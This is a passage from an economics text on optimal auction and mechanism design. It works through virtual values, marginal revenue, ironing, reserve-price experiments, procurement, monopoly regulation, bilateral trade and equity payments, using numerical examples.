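The seller must also commit to the reserve. If both bidders report values below 1/2, the seller knows that a sale would be profitable and has an incentive to try again to sell. According to the notes, bidders who expected a second attempt would bid differently in the first, so honest reporting would no longer be an equilibrium.

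### When the bidders differ

Suppose bidder 1's value is uniform on [0, 1] and bidder 2's is uniform on [0, 2]. Their virtual values are

φ₁(v₁) = 2v₁ − 1 and φ₂(v₂) = 2v₂ − 2.

The reserve prices are 1/2 for bidder 1 and 1 for bidder 2. When both values are above their reserves, bidder 2 wins only if 2v₂ − 2 exceeds 2v₁ − 1, which means v₂ must exceed v₁ by more than 1/2. If the values are 0.8 and 1.2, bidder 1 wins and pays 0.7, the lowest value at which bidder 1 would still have won. If bidder 2's value is 1.5 instead, bidder 2 wins and pays 1.3.

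The object can therefore go to the bidder who values it less in the optimal auction. The handicap makes it riskier for bidder 2 to understate a high value. Without it, a bidder 2 with a value of 1.8 would face only a rival who can't bid more than 1. Myerson noted that the rule generally discriminates against bidders whose values have higher upper limits.

A bidder can therefore be worse off when others expect them to have a high value. A bidder with value 0.8 has a virtual value of 0.6 if everyone believes their value is uniform on [0, 1]. If everyone believes it is uniform on [0, 2], the virtual value is −0.4 and the bidder cannot win.

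### Virtual value as marginal revenue

Most economists found optimal auction theory difficult and remote from ordinary price theory. In *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions*, Bulow and Roberts (1989) set out to show that the seller solves a textbook monopoly problem.

Suppose a shop has 100 customers who each want one unit, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a price of 0.70 it sells 30 units and earns 21.00. At 0.69 it sells 31 units and earns 21.39. The new customer pays 0.69, but the other 30 each pay 0.01 less, which costs the shop 0.30. The *marginal revenue* is therefore 0.39, which lies between the virtual values of 0.38 at a price of 0.69 and 0.40 at a price of 0.70.

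In general, let q = 1 − F(v) be the probability that a buyer's value is above v, and treat it as the quantity sold at price v. Revenue is then R(q) = q × v(q), where v(q) is the price at which the buyer buys with probability q. The slope of v(q) is −1/f(v), because raising the quantity by a small amount means lowering the price by that amount divided by the density. Therefore

R′(q) = v + q × (−1/f(v)) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

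The marginal revenue from a buyer of type v is that type's virtual value, φ(v). The rent subtracted in φ(v) is the revenue a monopolist loses on its existing customers when it lowers the price to sell more. A distribution is regular when marginal revenue never rises with quantity, so the revenue curve R(q) is concave.

Bulow and Roberts compared the auction to a monopolist with limited stock who sells in several markets at different prices. Each bidder corresponds to a whole market. In both problems, expected revenue is the sum of the marginal revenues of the buyers served, so the seller should serve buyers in descending order of marginal revenue until the stock runs out or marginal revenue turns negative. The solution is the same even though the monopolist only has to keep total sales within its stock, while the auctioneer must not promise more than one object for any list of reported values.

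In one numerical example, bidder A's value is uniform between 0 and 10 and bidder B's is uniform between 10 and 30. In an ascending auction, B always wins at A's value, for an average price of 5. A minimum bid of 10 raises revenue to 10. A minimum bid of 15 excludes A but raises expected revenue to 11.25, since B accepts three times out of four. The optimal auction compares marginal revenues, which are 2v − 10 for A and 2v − 30 for B, where v is the bidder's value. If A's value is 8 and B's is 17, these are 6 and 4, so A wins and pays 7. Expected revenue rises to about 12.08 because A sometimes buys when B's marginal revenue is lower.

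The same reasoning applies to a seller with k identical units and bidders who want one each. The k bidders with the highest positive marginal revenues win, and each pays the lowest value at which they would still have won.

Marginal revenue also helps compare auctions that are not optimal. In any auction that leaves the lowest types no rent, the seller's expected revenue equals the winner's expected marginal revenue. The matching auction earned 1/4 instead of 1/3 because it sometimes gave the object to the bidder with the lower marginal revenue. When bidders' value distributions differ, the first-price auction sometimes selects a bidder with a lower value than the second-price auction would. The first-price auction then earns more if those winners have higher marginal revenues on average than the bidders they displace.

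Bulow and Roberts stressed that the two problems also share unstated assumptions. Buyers are risk neutral, the seller can commit not to sell again later, and buyers do not resell. The analogy breaks down when buyers can resell. A monopolist's many customers would then form a competitive market, which pushes the monopolist toward a single price, but after an auction one winner bargains with one loser, and neither knows the other's value.

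*The Simple Economics of Approximately Optimal Auctions* (Alaei et al., 2012) extends the marginal-revenue interpretation of virtual value to buyers whose private information is more than a single number or whose payoffs are not linear in money. Maximizing marginal revenue may not be optimal for these buyers. The paper shows that it is still optimal under a condition called revenue linearity, and that the revenue shortfall grows smoothly as the setting moves away from that condition.

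### The virtual value is not the price

The equation E[T(v)] = E[φ(v)Q(v)] holds on average over types, but T(v) need not equal φ(v)Q(v) for each type. The notes on auction design compare T(v) with φ(v)Q(v). For a single buyer whose value is uniform on [0, 1], the optimal auction is a fixed price of 1/2.

| Buyer's value | Payment T(v) | φ(v)Q(v) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
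| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Among buyers with values between 0.5 and 1, the payment and the virtual value both average 0.5, but they are equal only for the buyer with value 0.75. The payment is the buyer's value minus the rent that buyer keeps, while the virtual value is the buyer's value minus the rent that other types keep because the seller serves this one. The buyer with value 0.6 keeps 0.1, but serving that type costs the seller 0.4 in rent to higher types. The buyer with value 1 keeps 0.5, but serving that type creates no rent for anyone else.

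A seller who charged φ(v) would collect nothing. The price for a report r would be 2r − 1, so every buyer with a value of at least 0.5 would report 0.5 and get the object for free.

### Ironing

Virtual values can fall as the type rises. This tends to happen when buyers form two groups and types in between are unlikely. An example is a buyer whose value is 4, 5 or 10, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

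| Value | Probability | Revenue from one buyer at this price | Virtual value | Ironed virtual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 10/7 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 10/7 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

Serving type 4 lets each higher type keep 1 more. The higher types together are as likely as type 4, so the virtual value of type 4 is 4 − 1 = 3. Serving type 5 lets type 10 keep 5 more. Type 10 is 1.5 times as likely as type 5, so the virtual value of type 5 is 5 − 1.5 × 5 = −2.5.

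With two such bidders, a seller who allocated by virtual value would prefer a bidder with value 4 to one with value 5. A bidder with value 4 would win with probability 0.45, and a bidder with value 5 would never win. No payments can make bidders report truthfully when the chance of winning falls as value rises.

*Ironing* fixes this by replacing the out-of-order virtual values with their probability-weighted average and treating those types alike. For types 4 and 5, the average is (0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 2.5)/0.7 = 10/7. The seller sells to a bidder with value 10 if there is one. Otherwise, because 10/7 is positive, the seller sells to a bidder picked at random.

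Why is this the best the seller can do? Types 4 and 5 contribute 1.5Q(4) − 0.5Q(5) to the revenue from each bidder, which we can rewrite as

(10/7)[0.5Q(4) + 0.2Q(5)] − (11/14)[Q(5) − Q(4)].

Truthful reporting requires Q(5) to be at least Q(4), so the last term never adds to revenue, and it is zero when the two types have the same chance of winning. The first term uses the ironed values, and giving the object to the bidder with the highest ironed value makes the total as large as possible. Myerson's general proof has the same two parts.

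With probability 0.51, at least one of the two bidders has a value of 10, so expected revenue is 0.51 × 10 + 0.49 × 10/7 = 5.8. Always selling to the bidder with the higher value would earn at most 5.25, and selling only to bidders with a value of 10 would earn 5.1.

The payments follow from the usual identity. When both bidders are in the pooled group, the winner pays 4. A bidder with value 10 who faces a pooled rival wins for certain and pays 7. Posing as a lower type would give this bidder a one-in-two chance of getting the object for 4, which is worth 3 to them, so 7 is the most the seller can charge. When both values are 10, the winner pays 10. Before learning the rival's type, a pooled bidder expects to pay 1.4 and a bidder with value 10 expects to pay 6.4. The average is 2.9 per bidder, which matches the total of 5.8.

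For longer lists of values, *A Duality-Based Unified Approach to Bayesian Mechanism Design* sets out a procedure:

1. Start at the highest type that has not yet been dealt with.
2. For each lower cut-off, compute the average virtual value of all the types from the cut-off up to this one.
3. Choose the cut-off with the highest average and give every type in that range this average.
4. Move to the next type below the range and repeat.

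In the example, type 10 keeps its own virtual value, because averaging it with type 5 would lower it to 5, and averaging it with both lower types would lower it to 4. Type 5 alone has a virtual value of −2.5, but types 4 and 5 together average 10/7, so the procedure pools them.

Ironing fills in a dip in the curve of expected revenue against the probability of sale. For example, if prices of 10, 5 and 4 sell to a single buyer with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 1, they earn expected revenues of 3, 2.5 and 4. The middle point lies below the straight line joining the other two, which has slope 10/7. Charging 10 with probability 5/7 and 4 with probability 2/7 sells half the time, as a price of 5 does, but earns about 3.29 instead of 2.5.

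Bulow and Roberts gave an example of a monopolist with 20 units to sell. The demand curve has a kink, so marginal revenue falls to 20 for the twentieth buyer and then jumps to 50. A single price of 60 sells all the units and earns 1,200. The monopolist can earn 1,250 by selling 15 units for certain at 65 and raffling the other five among the next 15 buyers, with the winners paying 55. The price of 65 is the highest that keeps the fifteenth buyer out of the raffle. That buyer values a unit at 70, so buying at 65 gives a gain of 5, and a one-in-three chance of a gain of 15 is also worth 5.

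With a single buyer and no limit on supply, the seller doesn't need a lottery. The ironed virtual value of type 4 is positive, so the best mechanism in the example is a price of 4.

Ties need not be broken at random. All the pooled bidders have the same ironed virtual value, so Bulow and Roberts observed that the seller could always favour the one whose name comes first in the alphabet. Giannakopoulos and Hahn (2024), in *Discrete Single-Parameter Optimal Auction Design*, proved more generally that, for finite sets of values, giving the object to the bidder with the highest non-negative ironed virtual value is optimal among all Bayesian incentive-compatible auctions, including lotteries. This auction can be deterministic, and honesty is a dominant strategy in it. Elkind had earlier shown only that it was optimal among auctions in which honesty is a dominant strategy.

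In the example, the seller could let bidder 1 win all ties. If it won, bidder 1 would pay 4 when bidder 2's value is below 10, and 10 otherwise. Bidder 2 would win, and pay 10, only when its value is 10 and bidder 1's is lower. Expected revenue is 3.7 from bidder 1 and 2.1 from bidder 2, again 5.8 in total.

### How much a reserve price is worth

The optimal auction requires the seller to know the distribution of values. Bulow and Klemperer showed in 1996 that the seller may do better to look for another bidder. If bidders are alike and their common distribution is regular, a second-price auction with n + 1 bidders and no reserve earns at least as much as the optimal auction with n bidders.

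*Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026) uses virtual values to prove that, with a regular distribution, a second-price auction with n + 1 bidders earns at least as much as the optimal auction with n. Among auctions for n + 1 bidders that always sell the object, the one with the highest expected revenue gives it to the bidder with the highest virtual value, even if that value is negative. With a regular distribution, this is the second-price auction. Another auction that always sells the object runs the optimal auction for the first n bidders and, if nobody meets the reserve, gives the object to the extra bidder for free. It earns exactly the optimal revenue with n bidders, so the second-price auction must earn at least that much. For values uniform on [0, 1], expected revenue is 1/2 with three bidders and no reserve, and 5/12 with two bidders and the best reserve.

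With two bidders and no reserve, each bidder faces a price equal to the rival's bid, which is a random draw from the distribution of values. The theorem therefore implies that, when selling to one buyer, a random price earns at least half as much as the best price. Drawing a price this way is equivalent to drawing a uniformly random quantity between 0 and 1, so the expected revenue is the area under the revenue curve. Because the curve bends downward, this area contains a triangle with base 1 and height equal to the best revenue, so it is at least half the best revenue. For values uniform between 0 and 1, the random price earns 1/6 and the best price 1/4.

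*Randomization beats Second Price as a Prior-Independent Auction* (2015) notes that when n bidders' values are drawn independently from the same regular distribution, a second-price auction without a reserve earns at least 1 − 1/n of the optimal revenue. With ten bidders, setting no reserve loses the seller at most 10% of that revenue.

These results could suggest that reserve prices hardly matter in practice. Empirical studies had also found that sellers set reserve prices well below the theoretical optimum. In *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2009) tested whether reserve prices matter by running a large field experiment on Yahoo's search advertising auctions.

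A search engine shows several advertisements for a keyword in order of the advertisers' bids. An advertiser pays only when a user clicks, and the price per click is the next-highest bid. Because several positions are for sale at once, truthful bidding is not an equilibrium, but the auction has a natural equilibrium to which Myerson's analysis applies. The expected number of clicks replaces the chance of winning, and the optimal reserve price is still the value per click at which the virtual value is zero.

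Ostrovsky and Schwarz calculated that reserve prices increase revenue much more in auctions for ad positions than in the sale of a single object. Suppose two advertisers have uniform values, and the top position gets one click while the second gets 0.7. Without a reserve, both advertisers get 0.7 clicks for free and compete only for the other 0.3, so revenue is 0.1. A reserve of 1/2 raises it to 0.475. With six bidders and each position getting 0.7 times as many clicks as the one above, the same reserve raises revenue by 45%, compared with less than a third of one percent for a single object.

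The experiment started from 461,648 keywords. Yahoo had a uniform reserve price of 10 cents per click, which it had reached by experimenting, moving up from 1 cent in 1998. For each keyword, the researchers and the company

- recorded the average number of bidders, and the average and spread of the bids, leaving out the highest bid because the theory doesn't determine it;
- simulated auctions in which values follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed shape with a long upper tail, and looked for the number of bidders and the distribution that best reproduced these figures;
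- computed the optimal reserve price from the estimated distribution.

The median estimated optimal reserve price was 20 cents. A tenth of the keywords had estimates of 9 cents or less, and a tenth had estimates of 72 cents or more. Almost 90% had estimates above the 10-cent reserve price in use. A randomly selected treatment group then received new reserve prices guided by these estimates, while the control group stayed at 10 cents.

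Revenue in the treatment group rose substantially relative to the control group. The increase was larger for keywords with many searches, high theoretical reserves, or few bidders. The theory predicts the last two patterns. The comparison was also demanding because the company had already raised the control group's reserve by trial and error.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the estimated reserves were the best ones, because revenue changes very little near the optimum and quite different reserves can yield almost the same revenue. In a simulation of a typical keyword with an optimal reserve of 37 cents, raising the reserve from 10 cents to 23.5 cents, halfway to the optimum, captured almost all of the possible gain. Ostrovsky and Schwarz used this finding when choosing the reserve levels, and suggested that it may explain why sellers' reserves are so often below the theoretical optimum.

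Two smaller experiments also tested reserve prices. In first-price online auctions of trading cards, Reiley found that reserves made a sale less likely but raised the bids, as the theory predicts. Brown and Morgan auctioned collectible coins and set reserves at 70% of the dealer's price. Revenue was significantly higher than with no reserve, even though fewer people bid.

In display advertising, publishers auction space on their pages one impression at a time. *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* reports an experiment at a major publisher in which reserve prices raised revenue by 35% compared with a reserve of zero. It also found evidence that advertisers need a minimum number of impressions for a campaign to reach enough people. An advertiser who loses one auction to a reserve price then has more reason to bid high in the next, so reserves can raise bids across many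 auctions. Myerson's model leaves out this effect because it treats each bidder's value as fixed before a single auction begins.

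## The same method with other goals: welfare, procurement and two-sided trade

A seller who wants revenue counts every unit of rent as a loss, but a government allocating licences may value the recipients' gains. A different goal can change which allocation rule is best but not the rent each rule requires, because the envelope formula follows from truthful reporting alone. The designer can therefore keep the formula and change only the value placed on rent.

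### A weight for any goal

Suppose the designer values a unit of money at 1 and a unit of rent left to type v at w(v). For each bidder, the designer maximises

E[T(v)] + E[w(v)U(v)].

If the lowest type has no rent, the first term is E[φ(v)Q(v)], the average virtual value. For the second term, let W(v) be the average of w over the types above v, who collect the extra rent when Q(v) rises. Then

E[w(v)U(v)] = E[W(v) × (1 − F(v))/f(v) × Q(v)],

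and the total weight on Q(v) is

φ(v) + W(v)(1 − F(v))/f(v) = v − (1 − W(v))(1 − F(v))/f(v).

The weight equals the virtual value when w = 0, and the designer maximises revenue. When w = 1, it equals v, so the object goes to whoever values it most. If the weight falls anywhere as the type rises, the designer irons it as before, and the payments still come from the payment identity.

Suppose a unit of rent is worth half a unit of revenue, and there are two bidders with values uniform on [0, 1]. The weight on a bidder with value v is v − (1 − v)/2, which is zero at v = 1/3, so the best reserve price is 1/3.

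| Reserve | Revenue | Total rent | Revenue plus half the rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 1/3 | 0.395 | 0.247 | 0.519 |
| 1/2 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.500 |

The designer may also care more about some types than others. If w(v) = 2(1 − v), gains to buyers with low values count most, and w averages 1. Then W(v) = 1 − v and the weight is v². Because v² is never negative and rises with v, the object should still always go to the buyer with the higher value, as it would if every type counted equally.

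Paying every type a lump sum of 1 costs 1 per person and is worth the average of w. If that average is above 1, the designer would want to pay out unlimited cash, so the problem needs a budget constraint.

### When payments are wasted

People sometimes pay with time spent in a queue or on paperwork, which burdens them and benefits nobody. *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning* (Hartline and Roughgarden, 2008) is motivated by computer systems, where a network can delay traffic and a mail system can make senders perform computations to deter spam.

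A wasted payment affects the payer's incentives exactly as cash does if both are measured in the same units, so the rents are the same. A designer who cares about the participants should therefore maximise rents alone, which puts a weight of (1 − F(v))/f(v) on Q(v).

For uniform values the weight is 1 − v, which falls as the type rises. Serving a low type leaves rent to the many types above it, so the designer would like to favour low types, but truthful reporting requires that the chance of winning never fall as the type rises. Ironing therefore replaces the weight with its average of 1/2 for every type, and the best rule is a lottery with no payments.

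With two bidders, the lottery gives a total expected rent of 1/2, while a second-price auction gives 1/3. The auction raises the expected value of the allocation from 1/2 to 2/3 by selecting the bidder with the higher value, but the winner's payment, which averages 1/3, is wasted.

If the two values are v₁ and v₂, with v₁ higher, the auction leaves the bidders v₁ − v₂ and the lottery leaves them (v₁ + v₂)/2 on average. Hartline and Roughgarden point out that the lottery is better exactly when v₁ is less than 3v₂. With uniform values, this happens with probability 2/3.

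Auctions do better when a few people have very high values. Suppose F(v) = 1 − 1/(1 + v)³ for all v ≥ 0. The weight is (1 + v)/3, which rises with v, so the object should go to the person with the higher value. The second-price auction now gives a total rent of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the lottery.

When the weight rises over some types and falls over others, the best rule can lie between the two. For identical bidders, Hartline and Roughgarden prove that a simpler rule always achieves at least a constant fraction of the best possible rent. The designer approaches the bidders in random order and offers each the object at a fixed wasted price until someone accepts. They also show that wasting payments, compared with collecting real ones, reduces the achievable surplus by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of participants. Without payments, the loss can be proportional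 to the number of participants, as when only one person in a hundred wants the object and the designer has to draw lots.

The same analysis applies to bidders who collude but cannot pay each other. Any money they pay the auctioneer is lost to the group, so a cartel whose members have uniformly distributed values does best by choosing its winner at random.

### Buying from suppliers who know their costs

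In procurement, a supplier's private type is its cost c, which lies between a and b. Let Q(c) be its chance of getting the contract and T(c) its expected payment. Its rent is U(c) = T(c) − cQ(c).

The derivation is the one for buyers with the direction reversed. The tempting lie is now to claim a higher cost, so the rent falls at rate Q(c) as the cost rises:

U(c) = U(b) + ∫_c^b Q(s) ds.

The buyer sets U(b) = 0. Hiring type s leaves rent to all suppliers with lower costs, who have probability F(s), so the buyer's expected payment is

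E[T(c)] = E[(c + F(c)/f(c)) Q(c)].

The term in brackets is the *virtual cost*, the cost of the work plus the extra rent to cheaper suppliers. If costs are uniform on [0, 1], the virtual cost is 2c, so a buyer who values the work at 1 should hire only suppliers with costs below 1/2. With one supplier, the buyer should offer a price of 1/2. With two, the buyer should hire the cheaper supplier if that supplier's cost is below 1/2, and pay the other supplier's cost or 1/2, whichever is lower.

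### Regulating a monopolist

Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, applied this reasoning to a regulator who sets a firm's price and subsidy according to the cost it reports. The quantity sold takes the place of the chance of winning. The regulator maximises consumer surplus plus α times the firm's profit, where α is between 0 and 1. If the price is p(c) when the firm reports a marginal cost of c, the optimal policy under the usual regularity condition is

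p(c) = c + (1 − α)F(c)/f(c).

This is the general weight with w = α, adapted to costs. Wei and Zou (2025), in *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy*, explain that the second term arises because requiring type c to produce one more unit forces the regulator to give an additional dollar to every firm with a lower cost. The factor 1 − α is the regulator's net loss from each dollar given to the firm.

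Armstrong and Sappington's *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (2005) gives a version with two possible costs. Suppose consumers buy 10 − p units at price p, and the firm's cost per unit is equally likely to be 2 or 4. A firm with cost 2 that claims a cost of 4 sells at the high-cost price and earns 2 more per unit than a firm whose cost really is 4.

| Regulator's weight on profit | Price if cost is 2 | Price if cost is 4 | Rent of the low-cost firm |
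|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Raising the high-cost price from 4 to 6 loses 2 in surplus when the cost is 4 and saves 4 in rent when the cost is 2. A regulator who cares only about consumers therefore gains from the increase. The low-cost price stays at 2 because the high-cost firm would not gain by posing as the low-cost one.

With α = 1, the rent doesn't lower the regulator's objective, so the regulator sets the price at marginal cost. A scheme from Loeb and Magat (1979) achieves this without any report. The firm chooses its price and the regulator pays it the whole consumer surplus at that price, so the firm maximizes its profit by pricing at marginal cost.

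The rent can disappear if a lower unit cost comes with a higher fixed cost. Suppose that the unit cost is either 2 or 4, that the low-cost firm's fixed cost is 14 higher, and that the regulator sets the price equal to the reported unit cost and reimburses the fixed cost that goes with the report. A low-cost firm that claims to be high-cost makes 2 on each of 6 units but forgoes 14 of reimbursement, so it loses 2. A high-cost firm that claims to be low-cost gets an extra 14 but loses 2 on each of 8 units, so it also loses 2. Both firms therefore report truthfully and earn no rent. Armstrong and Sappington report the general condition, which Lewis and Sappington found in 1989. In this example, it requires the gap in fixed costs to be between 12 and 16.

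All of this assumes the regulator can pay the firm. Wei and Zou study regulators who can tax but not subsidise, as when European state-aid rules forbid support. Such a regulator can reward a low-cost firm only by letting it charge more, and consumers then lose more than the firm gains. They find that the best policy is sometimes not to intervene. In other cases, under fairly simple conditions, the regulator should leave prices untaxed up to a benchmark and tax higher prices at increasing rates.

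The regulator must also know F to compute the virtual cost. Guo and Shmaya (2025), in *Robust Monopoly Regulation*, drop this assumption and look for the policy that minimizes worst-case regret, the gap between what the regulator gets and what a fully informed regulator would get. Under this criterion, a regulator who cares only about consumers should cap the firm's average revenue.

### One buyer and one seller

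When both sides have private information, both need rents, and the gains from trade may not cover those rents. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) studies a seller who values an object at c and a buyer who values it at v. Suppose c and v are both uniform on [0, 1] and the object changes hands whenever v is above c.

- The buyer trades with probability v, so the buyer's rent is at least v²/2, which averages 1/6.
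- The seller trades with probability 1 − c, so the seller's rent is at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6.
- The average gain from trade, counting cases with no trade as zero, is 1/6.

Truthful reporting therefore requires rents of 1/3, but trade produces a gain of only 1/6, so an outsider must supply the other 1/6. One mechanism that needs exactly this subsidy charges the buyer the seller's reported cost and pays the seller the buyer's reported value. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, but each side receives the entire gain v − c, so the outsider must pay an amount equal to the gain. No other payment rule can reduce the subsidy, because the allocation fixes the rents.

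The general theorem is that no mechanism can be Bayesian incentive compatible, individually rational and always efficient without a subsidy if the ranges of possible values and costs overlap and both densities are positive throughout. Writing G for the distribution of the seller's cost, the smallest subsidy is

∫ (1 − F(t))G(t) dt,

taken from the buyer's lowest value to the seller's highest cost. If the buyer's lowest value is above the seller's highest cost, trade is always efficient, and any fixed price between the two achieves it without a subsidy.

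The impossibility result depends on each of its conditions. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already found efficient mechanisms that need no subsidy, but some types expect to lose by taking part. The densities matter because, when there are gaps between the possible types, the chance of trading no longer fixes the rents exactly. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's cost is 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is 0 or 3, each with probability 1/2. The only efficient trade is between cost 1 and value 3, and a fixed price of 2 achieves it. But if the densities are positive over the whole of both ranges, however small they are between these points, full efficiency is impossible.

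### The best trade that pays for itself

Without a subsidy, the buyer's payments must cover what the seller receives. The buyer's expected payment is the average virtual value over trades, and the seller's expected receipt is at least the average virtual cost. With uniform types these are 2v − 1 and 2c, so the rule must satisfy

E[2v − 1 − 2c, counted only when they trade] ≥ 0.

The average gap between value and cost must therefore be at least 1/2 among the pairs who trade, but under efficient trade it is only 1/3. Giving up the trades with the smallest gaps raises this average with the least loss of surplus.

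If the pair trades only when the gap is at least g, the average gap when they trade is g + (1 − g)/3, which equals 1/2 when g = 1/4. They then trade with probability (3/4)²/2 = 9/32, so the expected gain is 9/32 × 1/2 = 9/64, about 84% of the efficient gain of 1/6.

The rule also follows from the general weight w when w = 2/3. The buyer's term is then v − (1 − v)/3 and the seller's is c + c/3, and the first is larger when v exceeds c by more than 1/4. The pair should trade as if each dollar of rent were worth two thirds of a dollar, because the budget makes rent costly even to a designer who only wants to maximise the gains from trade.

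A simple bargaining game achieves this optimum. The buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which a seller with cost c names 2c/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v names 2v/3 + 1/12. A seller with cost 0.6 therefore asks for 0.65 and a buyer with value 0.8 offers about 0.62, so they miss a trade worth 0.2. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no equilibrium of any other voluntary, unsubsidised bargaining game yields higher expected gains in this setting.

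A broker who controls all trade and wants to maximize profit should allow a trade only when the virtual value exceeds the virtual cost. Here that means the buyer's value v must exceed the seller's cost c by more than 1/2. When they trade, the broker charges the buyer c + 1/2 and pays the seller v − 1/2.

| Goal | Smallest gap that leads to trade | Expected gains | Rents of both traders | Money left over |
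|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient trade | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | −1/6 |
| Largest gains without a subsidy | 1/4 | 9/64 | 9/64 | 0 |
| Broker's profit | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/24 | 1/24 |

Gresik and Satterthwaite, in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, show that the expected inefficiency of the best mechanisms falls as the number of traders grows. The theorem also depends on quasi-linear payoffs. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, find that two privately informed parties can trade efficiently if they are risk averse enough or if their wealth affects their valuations enough.

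### When the same person may buy or sell

The shortfall also depends on who owns the object at the start. Suppose two partners each own half of a firm, their values for the whole firm are uniform on [0, 1], and the one with the higher value should end up owning all of it. A partner with value v expects to own a share v afterwards, so their expected change in ownership is v − 1/2. This change replaces Q in the envelope formula, and it is negative for partners with v < 1/2, who expect to sell.

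The rent now falls with the type up to 1/2 and then rises. If type 1/2, which gains least, gets no rent, type v has a rent of (v − 1/2)²/2, which averages 1/24 per partner, or 1/12 for both. Reallocation creates average gains of 1/6, so 1/12 is left over, whereas the separate buyer and seller had a deficit of 1/6. High types want to understate their values to buy at a low price, and low types want to overstate theirs to sell at a high price. A partner who doesn't know which role they will play has little to gain from either lie. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer proved in 1987 that partners can achieve full efficiency in some cases where their shares are nearly equal.

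The extra rent that an allocation requires thus depends on whether the person buys or sells. Selling a unit to type t raises the rent of higher types, while buying a unit from type t raises the rent of lower types. In *Knitting and Ironing* (Kang and Zheng, 2019), the same person has a virtual value of t − (1 − F(t))/f(t) as a buyer and t + F(t)/f(t) as a seller, and the person's type and the mechanism together determine which applies.

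In their setting, a planner assigns one desirable item and one undesirable item, such as a company headquarters and a nuclear plant. People differ in how much they value money, and the planner uses what the winner of the good item pays to compensate whoever takes the bad one. A companion paper, *Necessity of Auctions for Redistributive Optimality* (Kang and Zheng, 2019), characterises every mechanism that cannot be changed to benefit some types without hurting others. When such a mechanism treats identical people alike and sometimes assigns the bad item, types near both ends gain most and those in the middle gain least. Ironing is common even when distributions are regular, because the weights depend on whom the planner favours. The planner may then assign the bad item by lottery among the lowest types.

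Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour also study redistribution, but in markets where the roles of buyer and seller are fixed. Their planner cares about inequality both between and within the two sides. When sellers are poorer than buyers, the planner should charge buyers more than sellers receive and use the difference to pay every seller a lump sum, whether or not they trade. The Becker Friedman Institute gives the example of a ride-hailing platform that funds its drivers' insurance from the difference between what riders pay and what drivers receive.

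In *Optimal Design for Redistributions among Endogenous Buyers and Sellers*, Kang and Zheng (2022) let everyone in a large market choose whether to buy or sell, and prove that budget balance then never restricts the planner. Truthful reporting requires net purchases to rise with the type, so every buyer values the good more than every seller does. The planner can therefore charge buyers at least as much per unit as sellers receive. When roles are fixed, some active buyers value the good less than some active sellers, and the planner may have to pay more for a unit than it earns from selling it.

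If the planner returns any surplus equally and w averages 1, the general weight applies unchanged, with Q negative for sellers. Suppose types are uniform on [0, 1] and each person can buy or sell one unit. Setting w(t) = 2(1 − t) favours people with low types and makes the weight t². This weight rises with the type, so the best mechanism is an ordinary market with a price of 1/2.

Suppose the planner cares only about types between 3/8 and 5/8, with w = 4 there and 0 elsewhere. The weight rises to 0.75 at type 3/8, falls to 0.25 at type 5/8 and then rises again. Ironing pools all types from 1/4 to 3/4, and they neither buy nor sell. The planner buys from types below 1/4 at a price of 1/4 and sells to types above 3/4 at a price of 3/4. This makes a profit of 1/8 per person, which the planner pays out to everyone.

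The favoured types get 1/8 each, twice the 1/16 they would average at a single price of 1/2. People at either end get 3/8 instead of 1/2. Kang and Zheng prove that the best mechanism never needs more than two prices and three groups of this kind, whatever the planner's weights. The choice between this arrangement and a single price depends on how much the planner cares about people who would be nearly indifferent between buying and selling at the market price.

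## When payment is not in cash: solving the problem by comparison with a cash auction

In the regulator's, broker's and planner's problems, a payment of 10 costs every type 10. Many sales use payments that are not a fixed amount of cash. Oil companies pay governments a royalty on what a field earns, publishers pay authors a share of sales, and firms buy other firms with their own shares. The cost of such a payment to the winner depends on how much the project earns, which the winner usually knows better than the seller.

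### The form that makes a cash auction solvable

In a cash auction, a buyer of type v who reports z expects vQ(z) − T(z). The rules set Q(z) and T(z) from the report alone, and the private number v multiplies only Q(z). The envelope formula needs no more than this. So suppose that, in some other problem with independent types, we can write a participant's expected payoff as

θA(z) − B(z),

where θ is a private number and the rules set A and B from the report alone. Then the rent grows with θ at the rate A(θ), and A cannot fall as θ rises. We can also average the rents over types as before and subtract them from the surplus, which gives each θ a virtual value. Procurement has this form, with θ = −c and A equal to the chance of getting the contract.

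Now let a project bring in revenue v, which only the bidder knows, at a cost x, which everyone knows. The winner keeps a share k(z) of the revenue and gives the seller the rest, a form of payment called *equity*. The bidder's expected payoff is

[vk(z) − x]Q(z) = v × k(z)Q(z) − xQ(z).

This also has the required form, but A is now kQ, so the rent grows at a rate equal to the chance of winning times the share the winner keeps. In a cash auction the winner keeps all the revenue, so k = 1 and the rate is Q. With equity, two auctions can give every type the same chance of winning and still leave different rents, because the seller also chooses k.

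### Why a share has no fixed cash value

Suppose a project needs an investment of 1 and would bring in 3 under one bidder and 2 under another. In a second-price cash auction, the bidders offer 2 and 1. The stronger bidder wins, pays 1 and keeps 3 − 1 − 1 = 1.

If they bid with shares of the revenue instead, the weaker bidder offers half, since the other half just covers the investment. The stronger bidder offers two thirds, wins, and gives up half. The seller gets 1.5, and the winner has 0.5 left after paying for the investment.

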